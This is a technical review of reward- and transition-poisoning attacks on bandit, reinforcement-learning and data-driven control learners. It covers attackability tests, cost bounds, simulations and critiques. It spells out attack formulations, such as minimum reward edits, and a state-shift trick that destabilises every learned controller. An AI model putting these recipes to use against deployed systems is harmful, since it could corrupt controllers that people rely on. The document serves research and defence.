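Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, had already found intrinsic robustness in one-step tasks like these, called linear bandits. In their example the target has features (0, 1), its rivals have features (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the true weights are (1, 1). The rivals' features sum to (0, 4), four times the target's, so their rewards sum to four times the target's reward whatever the weights. If the target's reward stays at 1, at least one rival therefore earns 2 or more. Without the second rival the attacker would succeed,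 because weights of (−2, 1) give the target a reward of 1 and the first rival a reward of 0.

The example is robust only against cheap attacks. An attacker editing a fixed dataset could use the weights (0, −1), which give the target a reward of −1 and each rival −2. These weights change the target's own reward, so against a learner that keeps collecting data, the attacker would have to alter the reward every time the learner chose the target.

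The protection disappears if each action has its own weights. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) studied such a learner in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, using the example of a news site that recommends articles. The features describe the reader, and each article has a separate list of weights. An attacker edits the recorded clicks so that the site shows a chosen article to a chosen type of reader.

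Finding the smallest such edit is a convex quadratic program. It has a solution except in one narrow case, where two conditions both hold. First, the reader's features are orthogonal to those of every recorded reader of either the chosen article or some rival, so the learner predicts a reward of zero for both articles whatever the attacker does. Second, the bonus the learner adds for uncertainty does not favour the chosen article over that rival by the required margin.

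### A convex test for cheap attacks

A learner is no-regret if its total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, $T$. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ attackable if, for every no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than $T$.

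Their test looks for altered weights $\theta'_h$ that make the target as attractive as possible:

$$\varepsilon^*=\max_{\varepsilon,\;\theta'_1,\dots,\theta'_H}\;\varepsilon$$

subject to

$$Q'_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\;\ge\;Q'_h(s,a)+\varepsilon,$$

$$\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta'_h=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h,$$

$$\|\theta'_h\|_2\le\sqrt d.$$

Here $Q'_h$ is the Q-value under the altered rewards at step $h$ of an episode with $H$ steps. The first two conditions apply in every state that the target policy can reach at that step, and the first covers every action $a$ other than the target action. The second keeps the rewards of target actions unchanged, so the attacker alters nothing while the learner takes those actions. The third limits the size of the altered rewards. By the theorem, the target is attackable exactly when $\varepsilon^*>0$.

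Like the tabular attack, this problem is convex because the Q-values are linear in the unknown weights when the policy and transitions are fixed. This program maximises the margin and leaves out the attack cost, which the tabular attacker minimises for a fixed margin. Any positive margin is enough for a sublinear cost, although a smaller margin allows more departures from the target.

The program as written has a gap. It assigns a value to a wrong action as if the learner returned to the target policy immediately afterwards, and it sets no conditions in states that the target policy never reaches. Suppose the target policy earns 0.7 over two steps. A wrong first action earns 0 and leads to an unreached state, where the target policy would earn 0 but another action earns 1. The program assigns the wrong first action a value of 0, but a learner can earn 1 by taking it and then the other action.

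In the tabular case, the attacker can lower that last reward too, but shared features may prevent this. Adding the inequalities $V(s)\ge Q(s,a)$ that Banihashem and colleagues used for unspecified states would close the gap and keep the program convex.

### Why a positive margin is enough

Suppose $\varepsilon^*$ is positive and the altered weights make the target policy optimal. The attacker leaves the rewards unchanged when the learner follows the target policy and replaces them with rewards generated by the altered weights when it does not. All rewards then appear to the learner to come from an environment in which the target policy is optimal.

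Each departure from the target adds at least $\varepsilon^*$ to the learner's expected shortfall in that environment. If the total shortfall is $R_T$, the number of departures is therefore at most

$$\frac{R_T}{\varepsilon^*}.$$

For a no-regret learner, $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, so the number of departures also grows more slowly than $T$. The limit on the weights caps the cost of each departure, so the total cost is sublinear in $T$.

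In the example with target features (0.6, 0.6), the margin is 0.15, and the attacker changes the reward by 0.25 each time the learner chooses a rival. If the learner's shortfall over a million rounds is 1,000, it chooses a rival at most 6,667 times, so the attacker changes the rewards by at most about 1,667 in total, or less than 0.002 per round on average.

This attacker knows the true weights and transitions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also designed an attack that estimates what it needs while the learner is running. Under further assumptions about the learner and the data, the attack cost grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. A "not attackable" result from this method means only that it found no attack, and a different attack might still work.

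### Why a cheap attack needs a positive margin

To prove the converse, it is enough to find one no-regret learner that resists every cheap attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds). It fits the Q-values as a linear function of the features, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a cheap attack made this learner follow the target in nearly every episode. The proof then runs as follows:

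1. The learner takes each target action a number of times proportional to $T$, while the attacker's total change grows more slowly than $T$. The average change per visit tends to zero, so the learner's estimates for target actions approach the values they would have without an attack.
2. The bonuses for target actions also tend to zero, because the learner has tried those actions so often.
3. Whenever the learner picks a target action, its estimate plus bonus is at least as high as any rival's. The rivals' bonuses cannot be negative, so in the limit the target's estimated Q-value is at least as high as theirs.
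4. In the limit, the fitted weights yield a solution to the program with a margin of at least zero, which is impossible if $\varepsilon^*$ is negative.

The condition that target actions keep their original rewards therefore follows from the small budget. An attacker could alter those rewards, but not by enough to matter once the learner has many samples of them.

The argument does not cover the case $\varepsilon^*=0$. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues handle it separately by requiring a successful attack to make the target strictly better than its rivals. The example with target features (0.5, 0.5) falls under this case, and a direct argument works for LinUCB, the one-step counterpart of LSVI-UCB. The target's estimated reward is the average of its rivals' estimates, but its bonus is less than the average of theirs because the bonus is proportional to a norm of the features. At least one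 rival therefore always has a higher total, so LinUCB never picks the target, however large the attack.

For longer tasks, the theorem covers only a modified version of LSVI-UCB. The standard algorithm normally applies a constant penalty to large weights during fitting. The proof uses a penalty that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, which keeps the fitted weights within the program's limit. The modified learner's average regret still goes to zero, but the bound on its total regret grows as $T^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

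A more important limit is that a target can count as robust even when some learners in the same environment are easy to poison. By definition, a target is attackable only if cheap attacks exist against every no-regret learner, so one resistant learner is enough to make it robust.

In the example with features (0.5, 0.5) and a target reward of 0.75, suppose the learner ignores the features and keeps a separate average reward for each action. With a suitable exploration rule, this is also a no-regret learner. An attacker who reports zero whenever the learner picks a rival action soon makes it choose the target almost every time, and alters only a sublinear number of rewards. The robustness that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call intrinsic to the environment therefore also depends on the learner using the shared features.

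### Limits on rewards in tabular problems

Even without shared features, a limit on the range of rewards can rule out a cheap attack. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved this with two states, A and B, in which the agent can stay or move. Each episode has two steps, rewards are not discounted, and the attacker has to keep every reward between 0 and 1. The average rewards are:

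| State | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent to stay in whichever of the two states it is in, but can alter only the rewards for moving. Staying in A twice earns 0.5. Moving to B and then staying there earns the reward for moving plus 0.6. The attacker can cut the reward for moving to 0 but no further, so leaving A is still better by 0.1.

An attacker who could also edit the target actions would succeed by raising the reward for staying in A to just over 0.3. The changes to the rewards add up to more than 0.1 in every episode that starts in A, so the total change grows in proportion to the number of such episodes.

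Replacing the agent's actions does not solve the problem either. If the attacker secretly changes a move out of A into a stay, the agent earns 0.25 and remains in A, exactly as if it had chosen to stay. The two choices then have equal value, so staying is not strictly better.

An attacker who can change both actions and rewards can succeed. Whenever the agent picks a wrong action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The wrong action then leads to the same next state as the target action but appears to earn less. Rangi and colleagues proved that for learners whose shortfall grows as $\sqrt T$, the amount of tampering this attack requires grows at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The attacker doesn't need to know the rewards or transitions. If rewards are unbounded, the attacker can succeed by changing rewards alone, again with about $\sqrt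 T$ tampering, by reporting a large negative reward for every wrong action.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give $\varepsilon^*=-0.1$ for this example, which is correct if altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1 and episodes can start in either state. The limit on the weights in their program would not produce this value, because with four state-action pairs it allows a weight as low as −2, so the attacker could make moving out of A unattractive.

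*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* shows that the ℓ∞ bounds for batch attacks, with the margin set to zero, also apply to a Q-learning agent when there is a cap of $\Delta$ on how much the attacker can change each reward. Let $g$ be the target policy's largest shortfall in original Q-value. The attacker cannot keep the agent on the target policy if $\Delta<\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,g$, and can do so in all but a finite expected number of rounds if $\Delta>\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,g$. The bounds do not settle the cases in between, and that range can be wide. In a five-state chain where the attacker wanted the agent to keep walking into a wall, the thresholds were 0.0069 and 0.132, and attacks with a cap of 0.1 succeeded in simulation.

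The cap also affects how quickly an attack works. An attack that always made the same change for a given state and action took about 9,400 of 100,000 rounds to work with a cap of 0.2, while one that adjusted to the agent's current Q-values took about 30 rounds with a cap of 1.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues write that their theorem reproduces the upper threshold, $\Delta_3=\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,g$, with $\varepsilon^*=2(\Delta-\Delta_3)/(1+\gamma)$. This is contradicted by the two-state example from the start of the report, in which staying earns 1 and moving earns 0. If the target is to always move, $g=1$ and the threshold is 0.95, so by the formula a cap of 0.97 should give a positive margin.

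With that cap, the Q-learning attack succeeds, but it raises the reward for moving by about 0.95 and has to keep doing so for as long as the agent obeys. If the rewards for moving must stay at 0, the attacker can lower the reward for staying only to 0.03, so staying remains the better choice. An attack can therefore stay within a cap on each change while the total change it makes grows in proportion to time.

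### Tests on simulated control tasks

Few realistic tasks are exactly linear. To test their theorem, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a method called contrastive representation learning (CTRL), which learns features that make a task's rewards and transitions approximately linear. They applied it to three simulated control tasks and gave the attacker a different goal in each:

- In Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot should run forwards. The attacker wanted it to run backwards.
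- In MountainCar, a car should climb a hill. The attacker wanted it to climb the opposite one.
- In Pendulum, the agent should balance a pendulum upright. The attacker wanted it held out sideways at 90 degrees.

For each task they collected 100 learned representations that the program classed as attackable and 100 that it classed as robust. They then attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes in each, with full knowledge of the representation. They judged the result in two ways. The cost measure fitted a straight line to the attacker's cumulative cost early in the run and checked whether the later cost fell below it. The behaviour measure checked whether the learner ended up doing what the attacker wanted. The table shows how often the result matched the prediction:

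| Task | Attackable, by cost | Attackable, by behaviour | Robust, by cost | Robust, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The attack thus succeeded in 97–100% of the cases where the program predicted success and failed in 88–95% of those where it predicted failure. The theorem describes what happens as the number of episodes grows without limit, so the attack's success in the other 5–12% of these "robust" cases does not refute it. The measures are also crude. Half-Cheetah counted as poisoned if its average speed was negative, which could happen without the learner adopting the target policy.

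The attack's failures are weaker evidence than its successes. The attack takes its altered rewards from the program's solution, which does not make the target strictly best when $\varepsilon^*$ is zero or negative. This attack's failure does not show that a differently designed one would also fail, so a defender has to rely on the theorem for that conclusion.

The theorem covers only the learned representation. CTRL produces different features each time it runs, and the same task yielded both attackable and robust representations. Showing that one set of features is robust therefore does not show that Half-Cheetah itself is robust. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold for the original task.

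They also tested how errors in a representation affect the program's answer, using artificial linear MDPs with 20 states, five actions and ten features. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to the reward weights, the answer was right in at least 98% of cases where $\varepsilon^*$ was more than 0.1 away from zero, but in only 60% of cases closer to zero. Noise in the transitions never changed the answer, but even small errors in the features often did. A defender who relies on learned features therefore needs to know how accurate they are before trusting a finding of robustness.

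## Simulations of altered rewards

Besides the two-state example, Ma and colleagues ran their attack on two grid worlds and a simulated vehicle. Each grid world's dataset held one record per state-action pair, and the attacker demanded a margin of 0.1. They solved every attack twice, once for the smallest ℓ2 cost and once for the smallest ℓ1 cost:

| Task | Records | ℓ2 cost (norm of original rewards) | ℓ1 cost (norm of original rewards) | Rewards changed under ℓ1 |
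|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut grid | 72 | 2.64 (21.61) | 3.27 (105) | 1 |
| Two-goal grid | 124 | 0.38 (11.09) | 1.05 (121) | 12 |
| Vehicle | 400 | 0.73 (112.94) | 5.44 (2,088.57) | 10 |

### A shortcut through penalty cells

In the shortcut grid, an agent walks from a start cell to a goal. The reward is −1 for an ordinary move, −10 for entering a grey cell and 2 for reaching the goal. After that, every action keeps the agent at the goal with a reward of 0. The best policy takes a long detour around the grey cells, but the attacker wants the agent to walk straight through them.

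The edit sizes that Ma and colleagues published fit a discount factor of 0.9, a long route of twelve moves and a short route of four, with the grey cells on its first two moves. With the original rewards, the short route is worth

$$-10-0.9\times10-0.81\times1+0.729\times2=-18.35,$$

and the long route is worth −6.23. Including the margin, the attacker has to improve the short route by 12.22 relative to the long one.

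The ℓ1 attack does this with a single edit, raising the reward for going up in the terminal state from 0 to 3.27. An agent at the goal can repeat that action forever, which is worth $3.27/(1-0.9)=32.7$ on arrival. Discounted to the start cell, this is worth 21.5 by the short route and 9.2 by the long one, so arriving eight moves sooner makes up for both penalties.

A learner that fixes all terminal rewards at zero would be unaffected by this edit. The attacker would then have to alter rewards along the routes, where a change of 1 shifts the comparison by at most 1. The ℓ1 cost would be at least 12.2, nearly four times as high. The attack's cost is low largely because the learner models the goal as an ordinary state where rewards keep arriving.

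The ℓ2 attack spreads the change over 16 rewards in proportion to their effect. It raises the reward for the short route's first move by 0.572 and lowers the reward for the long route's first move by the same amount. Because of discounting, each later edit along a route is 0.9 times the previous one. Both routes end with the same move into the goal, and its reward rises by 0.238 because the agent collects it sooner by the short route. The edit to the terminal reward is still by far the largest, at 2.139.

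### Two goals

The two-goal grid has a nearer goal with a reward of 1 and a farther one with a reward of 2. All other moves have a reward of −1, so the extra moves needed to reach the farther goal lose more than its larger reward gains, and the best policy goes to the nearer goal. The attacker wants the agent to go to the farther one. This requires a much smaller change to the rewards than in the shortcut grid, because there are no penalties of −10 to overcome.

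The ℓ2 attack changes about 50 rewards here and the ℓ1 attack only 12. The ℓ1 edits are sparse because the attack is a linear program, and at least one optimal edit changes no more rewards than there are margin constraints met with equality. In the shortcut grid, only the constraint at the start cell is met with equality, so one edit is enough. In the two-goal grid, the attacker probably has to reverse the agent's choice in several cells along the way.

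### The vehicle

The vehicle moves in a plane, and its state is its position and velocity. At each step the controller applies a force for 0.1 seconds. The loss penalises speed, force and distance from the origin, so the optimal controller drives the vehicle to the origin and stops it there. Ma and colleagues recorded 400 steps with random forces, starting from position (1, 1), and attacked the controller so that it would stop the vehicle at (0, 1) instead.

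The controller learned from the edited file matched the target to every printed digit. The target is mild, however, because the gain $K$ is the same to two decimal places before and after the attack. Only the offset $k$ changes, from almost zero to (−0.01, 1.35), so the vehicle responds to errors as before but heads for a different point. The limits on feasible targets apply to attacks that change the gain, which the experiment does not test.

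The edit is small even for a mild target. A simple way to install the controller is to recalculate every reward from a loss centred on (0, 1). This changes each reward by the vehicle's second coordinate minus 0.5, and the changes to the first three records alone have an ℓ2 norm of about 0.78. The solver's changes to all 400 records have a norm of 0.73. This is possible because many losses have the same optimal controller, and the solver found one that fits the recorded rewards closely.

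### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS, which published the paper by Ma and colleagues, also published its reviews. One reviewer proposed the correction described earlier, subtracting the mean reward before calculating the cost ratio.

The correction matters for these tasks because nearly all their rewards are negative. In the shortcut grid, the two norms of the original rewards imply 63 rewards of −1, four of −10, one of 2 and four of 0. Subtracting their mean raises the ratio from 12.2% to 14.6%. The ratio more than doubles for the other two tasks, from 0.65% to 1.7% for the vehicle and from 3.4% to roughly 9% for the two-goal grid. The attacks remain small by this measure.

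The shortcut grid supports the same reviewer's warning that a small ratio can conceal one very large edit. The terminal edit makes up 65% of the squared ℓ2 cost and is the entire attack under ℓ1. No original reward in that file exceeds 2, so both versions of the attack create a new highest reward, which a simple range check would catch. The objection is weaker for the two-goal grid, where the largest ℓ2 edit is 0.262. The vehicle's ten ℓ1 edits average 0.54, compared with an average reward of about −5.2.

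Another reviewer found the experiments "underwhelming" because the problems were so small, and asked whether the optimisation failed to scale. The tasks are tiny, but computing time is probably not the reason, at least for the tabular attack, since Rakhsha and colleagues later solved a similar rewards-only problem with 100 states in under a second. The kind of learner is a more serious restriction, because a table can't represent a task with camera images or many continuous variables. The meta-review of Ma and colleagues' paper made this point, calling offline learning with such simple algorithms "far from real applications".

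### What the runs leave open

The attack's optimisation problem includes the learner's formulas as constraints, so running the learner on the altered dataset confirms that the solver and the code produce the policy guaranteed by the proof. The simulations provide little evidence about attackers who know less, because the attacker in every run had the full dataset and the exact algorithm.

In the shortcut grid, a small error about the learner's discount factor can make the attack fail. Suppose the attacker makes the edit of 3.27 but the learner's discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.9. The short route is then worth 0.37 and the long route 1.33, so the learner keeps to the long route. An attacker unsure of the discount factor would need a larger edit.

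Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse attacks can be harder to detect, but they did not run a detector, and their own datasets give reasons to doubt it. In the grid worlds, every original reward is a whole number, so a reward of −0.988 would stand out however small the edit. The vehicle's original rewards fit a quadratic loss exactly. After the sparse attack, 390 still do and ten do not, so the ten are easy to find.

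The ℓ2 attack on the vehicle would be harder to spot. Any part of an edit that a quadratic loss cannot fit makes the edit larger without changing what the learner estimates, so the smallest successful edit in the ℓ2 norm has no such part. The edited rewards therefore still fit a quadratic loss exactly, though a different one from the original. The simulated rewards contained no noise, but real rewards usually do, and it could hide either kind of edit.

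### Larger tests

No one appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments. *COPA* (2022), a paper on certified defences, called it an open problem to poison an offline dataset without knowing the learner's algorithm.

Xu and colleagues later studied that problem on a larger scale, using standard datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots and neural-network learners. Their attack trains its own good policies and a bad one on the data, then lowers the rewards for actions close to those of the good policies and raises them for actions close to those of the bad one.

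Across six combinations of dataset and learner, the attack cut the summed performance score by about a third, from 488 to 331. The effect varied widely; one walking robot's score fell from 80.2 to 31.9, and another's from 81.8 to 73.1. Reversing the sign of every reward only lowered the second robot's score to 67.7, because the learner stays close to the behaviour in its data. Reversing a random 30% of the rewards did little in five of the six cases.

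These attacks had far larger budgets than the ones on the grids and the vehicle. Xu and colleagues allowed a total change equal to reversing 30% of the rewards, which is about 60% of the rewards' ℓ1 norm. The ℓ1 attacks of Ma and colleagues used between 0.3% and 3.1% of the norm. The results are not directly comparable because the learners, tasks and goals all differ, but they don't support assuming that such small changes would also work against neural networks.

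Two more recent papers report stronger effects. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that allocating a perturbation budget across the whole dataset did more damage in simulated control tasks, and left a smaller detectable trace, than spreading it uniformly. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes direct access to a victim's rewards as unrealistic and instead poisons the data through ordinary interactions with a third-party policy. With 3% of the data corrupted, its attack reached a peak success rate above 90% and cut the victim's returns by 80%. Neither paper computes a provably smallest edit. The tests on learned representations by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues were also simulations.

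### Deployed systems

There is no documented case of someone altering recorded rewards to change the policy of a deployed system. The closest candidate is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks in 2016. They did this by talking to it, not by editing recorded rewards. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* cites Tay as motivation, along with a hypothetical chatbot that treats an angry reply as a negative reward.

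*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists Tay among four prominent cases of data poisoning. The others are manipulations of Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION, a Russian-linked network that plants content where language models may pick it up, and a research study that corrupted data for predicting doses of the drug warfarin. All three concern text, images or medical records. So does a case in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026), in which false posts led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

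These cases show that people tamper with the data AI systems use, but they provide no evidence about how often anyone tampers with rewards. An operator who kept no clean copy of a reward file might never notice a change to it.

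## Simulations of altered transition records

An attacker can also leave the rewards unchanged and alter the recorded states, control inputs or sensor readings. The learner then estimates the wrong dynamics, and a controller designed for them may fail on the real system. Researchers have made such attacks work in simulation, but usually without a guarantee that the changes were the smallest that would succeed.

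The simulations cover attacks on two kinds of learner. Indirect methods, which include certainty-equivalence learners, fit a model of the system and compute a controller from it. Direct methods compute a controller from the records without fitting a model.

### Falsified states in linear control

King and colleagues attack an indirect learner of a continuous-time system. The learner knows the loss matrices $Q$ and $R$ in advance and estimates $A$ and $B$ from the records. An attacker can change its controller by editing states but not by editing rewards.

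For a system with one state variable, $A=0$ and $B=Q=R=1$, the optimal gain is −1. If false records lead the learner to estimate $A$ as 0.75, the state seems to drift away from zero by itself, so the learner chooses a gain of −2 and pushes back twice as hard as it should.

With more variables, the attacker needs an altered matrix $\tilde A$ and a matrix $P$ that satisfy

$$\tilde A^\top P+P(\tilde A+\hat BK^\dagger)+Q=0,\qquad RK^\dagger=-\hat B^\top P,\qquad P\succeq0.$$

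These equations are nonlinear because the unknowns $\tilde A$ and $P$ multiply each other. This difficulty would disappear if the system had as many independent inputs as state variables, because $\hat B$ would then be invertible and the target gain would determine $P$. But the systems King and colleagues simulated have four state variables and only one or two inputs.

Finding the false states is a separate problem. In a continuous recording, each state is the result of one step and the start of the next, so the least-squares estimate is not linear in the edited states. Suppose a learner estimates the factor by which an uncontrolled state grows per step. The recordings (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1.5) both give a factor of 1, but their average, (1, 1.5, 1.25), gives about 1.04.

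King and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem. They look for the $\tilde A$ closest to the learner's original estimate, then generate false states by simulating the altered system with the recorded inputs. To find $\tilde A$, they use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which adjusts $\tilde A$ and $P$ in turn, holding the other fixed, and penalises violations of the equations. Each step is convex, but the iterations may converge to a point that is not optimal. Even an exact solution would minimise the change to the matrix rather than the change to the data.

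In a test with randomly chosen dynamics, every entry of the learned gain came within 0.14 of a target whose entries ranged up to 9.36. This required a large distortion of the dynamics. The published matrices differ by 2.80 in the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), about twice the norm of the original estimate.

In the other test, the learner controlled a car's active suspension. The target was the gain that would be optimal if the spring's stiffness were 2,000 newtons per metre instead of 16,000.

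| Gain applied to | Learned without attack | Target | Learned after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body position | −0.31 | −1.74 | −1.70 |
| Body velocity | −2.57 | −2.53 | −2.62 |
| Wheel position | 30.52 | 32.10 | 30.80 |
| Wheel velocity | 2.21 | 2.26 | 2.25 |

The attack moved the gain on wheel position only about 18% of the way to its target, and it moved the gain on body velocity in the wrong direction. The attacked suspension took slightly longer to settle, and King and colleagues count the attack as a success with small errors. The dynamics of the softer suspension would have produced the target almost exactly, so the shortfall comes from the approximate search rather than from an impossible target.

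### A controller fitted without a model

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods (Extended version)*, attack a direct method called virtual reference feedback tuning (VRFT). The designer specifies how the controlled system should respond to commands. From the recorded outputs $y$, the method works out which commands would have produced them if the system already responded that way, and what signals the controller would then have received. It chooses the controller's parameters $\theta$ so that its response to those signals matches the recorded inputs $u$ as closely as possible:

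$$\hat\theta=\bigl(\Phi(y)^\top\Phi(y)\bigr)^{-1}\Phi(y)^\top u.$$

The matrix $\Phi(y)$ contains the signals after each component of the controller has processed them. The fitted parameters are linear in the inputs but not in the outputs.

Because the least-squares estimate is linear in the recorded inputs, an attacker can change it from $\hat\theta$ to $\theta^\dagger$ by adding $\Phi(y)(\theta^\dagger-\hat\theta)$ to those inputs. This is the smallest such edit in the ℓ2 norm, because any component orthogonal to the columns of $\Phi(y)$ would enlarge the edit without affecting the estimate. An attacker can therefore find the exact minimum edit against some direct methods too.

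Russo and Proutiere prove that an attacker with a large enough budget can make the learner estimate any chosen parameters by altering the inputs. Their formula replaces the inputs with $\Phi(y)\theta^\dagger$. This also removes any mismatch between the original inputs and the learner's best fit, so the edit is larger than necessary when such a mismatch exists.

Their main attack has no target. The attacker may change the inputs and outputs by limited amounts and tries to make the learned controller fit the original data as badly as possible:

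$$\max_{u',\,y'}\;\frac1N\bigl\|u-\Phi(y)\,\hat\theta(u',y')\bigr\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|u'-u\|\le\delta_u,\;\;\|y'-y\|\le\delta_y.$$

This bilevel problem is not convex.

### Why a convex objective does not help here

With the outputs fixed, the attacker's objective is a convex function of $u'$, because it is the squared length of a linear expression. Russo and Proutiere describe the problem as convex in the input data, but it is not a convex program, because the attacker maximises this function rather than minimising it.

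The difference matters because a convex function can have several local maximums on the boundary of the permitted set. On the interval from −1 to 2, the function $x^2$ has a local maximum of 1 at $x=-1$ and a global maximum of 4 at $x=2$. A search that starts at $x=-0.5$ and always moves uphill stops at $x=-1$.

In many dimensions, a local search can get stuck in far more places. If the attacker may change each of $N$ inputs by up to a fixed amount, the permitted set is a box with $2^N$ corners, and maximising a convex quadratic function over a box is NP-hard in general. If the attacker instead faces a single limit on the ℓ2 norm of the changes, specialised algorithms can find the global maximum over the inputs. These algorithms do not solve the whole attack, because the objective is not convex in the outputs. Russo and Proutiere alternate between inputs and outputs, improving each with a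 local search.

They tested the attack on a standard model of a flexible transmission, with a six-parameter controller and 512 samples. The experiment that produced the data used either a single pulse or random noise as its input. The table shows how often the learned controller made the system unstable:

| Limit on input change | Limit on output change | Pulse | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
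| 10% | 5.7% | 0.78% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 1% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 1.56% | 88.9% |

The limits are percentages of the norm of the original signals. Random changes to the inputs, limited to 20%, had little effect on the learner's error, so the damage came from how the attacker designed the edits, not merely from their size.

The pulse results show that a failed attack can understate what an attacker could do. Raising the output limit from 1% to 5.7% cut the share of unstable systems from 47.1% to 1.56%. The higher limit permits every edit that the lower one does, so the attacker could have destabilised the system at least as often as before. The attack succeeded less often because it maximises the fitting error, and in this experiment a larger error did not mean a less stable system.

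Russo and Proutiere also state an upper bound on how far an attack can move the parameters, but it can fail when the attacker shrinks the outputs, so a defender cannot rely on it as a limit on the damage. Suppose the controller has one parameter, $\Phi(y)=y$, and the input and output are both a single pulse of height 1, so that $\hat\theta=1$. Dividing the output by ten raises $\hat\theta$ to 10, a change of 9, but the bound allows a change of at most 0.9.

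### A simulated apartment in Stockholm

In *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021) simulated the same attack on a digital replica of one apartment in the KTH Live-In Lab, a residential test building in Stockholm. The replica was made with the building-simulation software IDA ICE.

The controller adjusts the ventilation airflow to keep the living room at 21 °C. It learned from 100 or 1,000 temperature readings, taken nine minutes apart while the airflow varied at random. In one version of the experiment, the airflow command nearly always stayed between zero and the maximum, while in the other it varied so widely that it often hit those limits. Russo and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each of the four combinations of number of readings and airflow variation.

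Without an attack, every controller performed well over two simulated weeks, except when the learner had only 100 readings and the command often hit the limits, in which case 84% did. The attack made temperature control worse, particularly where the command had often hit the limits.

In the experiment with the narrower range of airflow, the attack did less damage to controllers that learned from 100 readings than to those that learned from 1,000, and Russo and colleagues conclude that smaller datasets are more robust. The evidence for this is weak because their search, which started from 20 random points at each step, was not guaranteed to find the worst edit and may have worked less well on the small datasets.

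### Changing the system while the learner watches

A learner can also learn a wrong model from accurate records if someone changes the system while the learner is collecting them. Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2025) study this in *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control*. Direct and indirect methods both learn the wrong controller because the data describe the altered system, which exists only temporarily.

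In their main case the usual roles are reversed. The learner is an adversary who wants to disturb an aircraft as much as possible for a given effort, and the deceiver is the defender. The defender adds feedback $\Lambda s$, so the adversary observes $A+B_u\Lambda$ instead of $A$, where $B_u$ describes the effect of the defender's controls. The defender chooses $\Lambda$ to minimise

$$\|K(\Lambda)-\bar K\|_F^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda^\top\Gamma\Lambda).$$

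Here $K(\Lambda)$ is the gain the adversary will learn, $\bar K$ is the gain the defender wants it to learn, and $\Gamma$ penalises large interventions.

In a one-variable example, the state normally decays towards zero at a rate of 1. If the adversary had accurate data, its optimal attack would destabilise the system. If the defender makes the state decay at a rate of 5.1 during the observation period, the adversary learns a gain of only 0.2, which is too weak to destabilise the system.

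The learned gain depends on $\Lambda$ through a Riccati equation, so the problem is generally not convex. Fotiadis and colleagues solve it with a form of gradient descent. They prove that the method converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, under conditions on the target and the step size. That point is a minimum if the penalty $\Gamma$ is large enough, but a large penalty also keeps the defender further from its target.

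The method was tested on a linear model of the ADMIRE benchmark aircraft, with an adversary who could use two of the aircraft's seven actuators. The defender tried to make the adversary learn a gain of zero. Nine of the gain's ten entries fell below 28% of what the adversary would otherwise have learned, while the tenth stayed at 94%.

The benefit of deception depended on how strongly the adversary's objective penalised effort. In the main test, the attack was mild even without deception, and deception reduced the aircraft's total squared deviation by only about 4%. With a penalty one third as large, deception prevented the attack from destabilising the aircraft.

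Someone could use the same method to mislead an ordinary controller. Fotiadis and colleagues call this problem inherently convex, a description that fits the learner's problem better than the deceiver's. For a one-variable system with $A=0$ and all other coefficients and loss weights equal to 1, the learned gain is −1. If the deceiver wants a gain of −10 and $\Gamma$ is less than 8, its objective curves downwards at $\Lambda=0$, so it is not convex.

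### Making every stabilising controller fail

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that need no optimisation. In the simplest, the attacker adds $\delta s_t$ to each recorded next state $s_{t+1}$, so the records appear to come from a system with matrix $A+\delta I$. If $|\delta|\ge2$, every linear controller that stabilises the apparent system destabilises the real one.

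The proof compares eigenvalues, which determine whether the state grows or shrinks. With gain $K$, the real system evolves according to $A+BK$ and the apparent one according to $A+BK+\delta I$. Each real eigenvalue $\lambda$ therefore corresponds to an apparent eigenvalue $\lambda+\delta$. The learner makes sure that $|\lambda+\delta|<1$, so

$$|\lambda|\;\ge\;|\delta|-|\lambda+\delta|\;>\;2-1=1.$$

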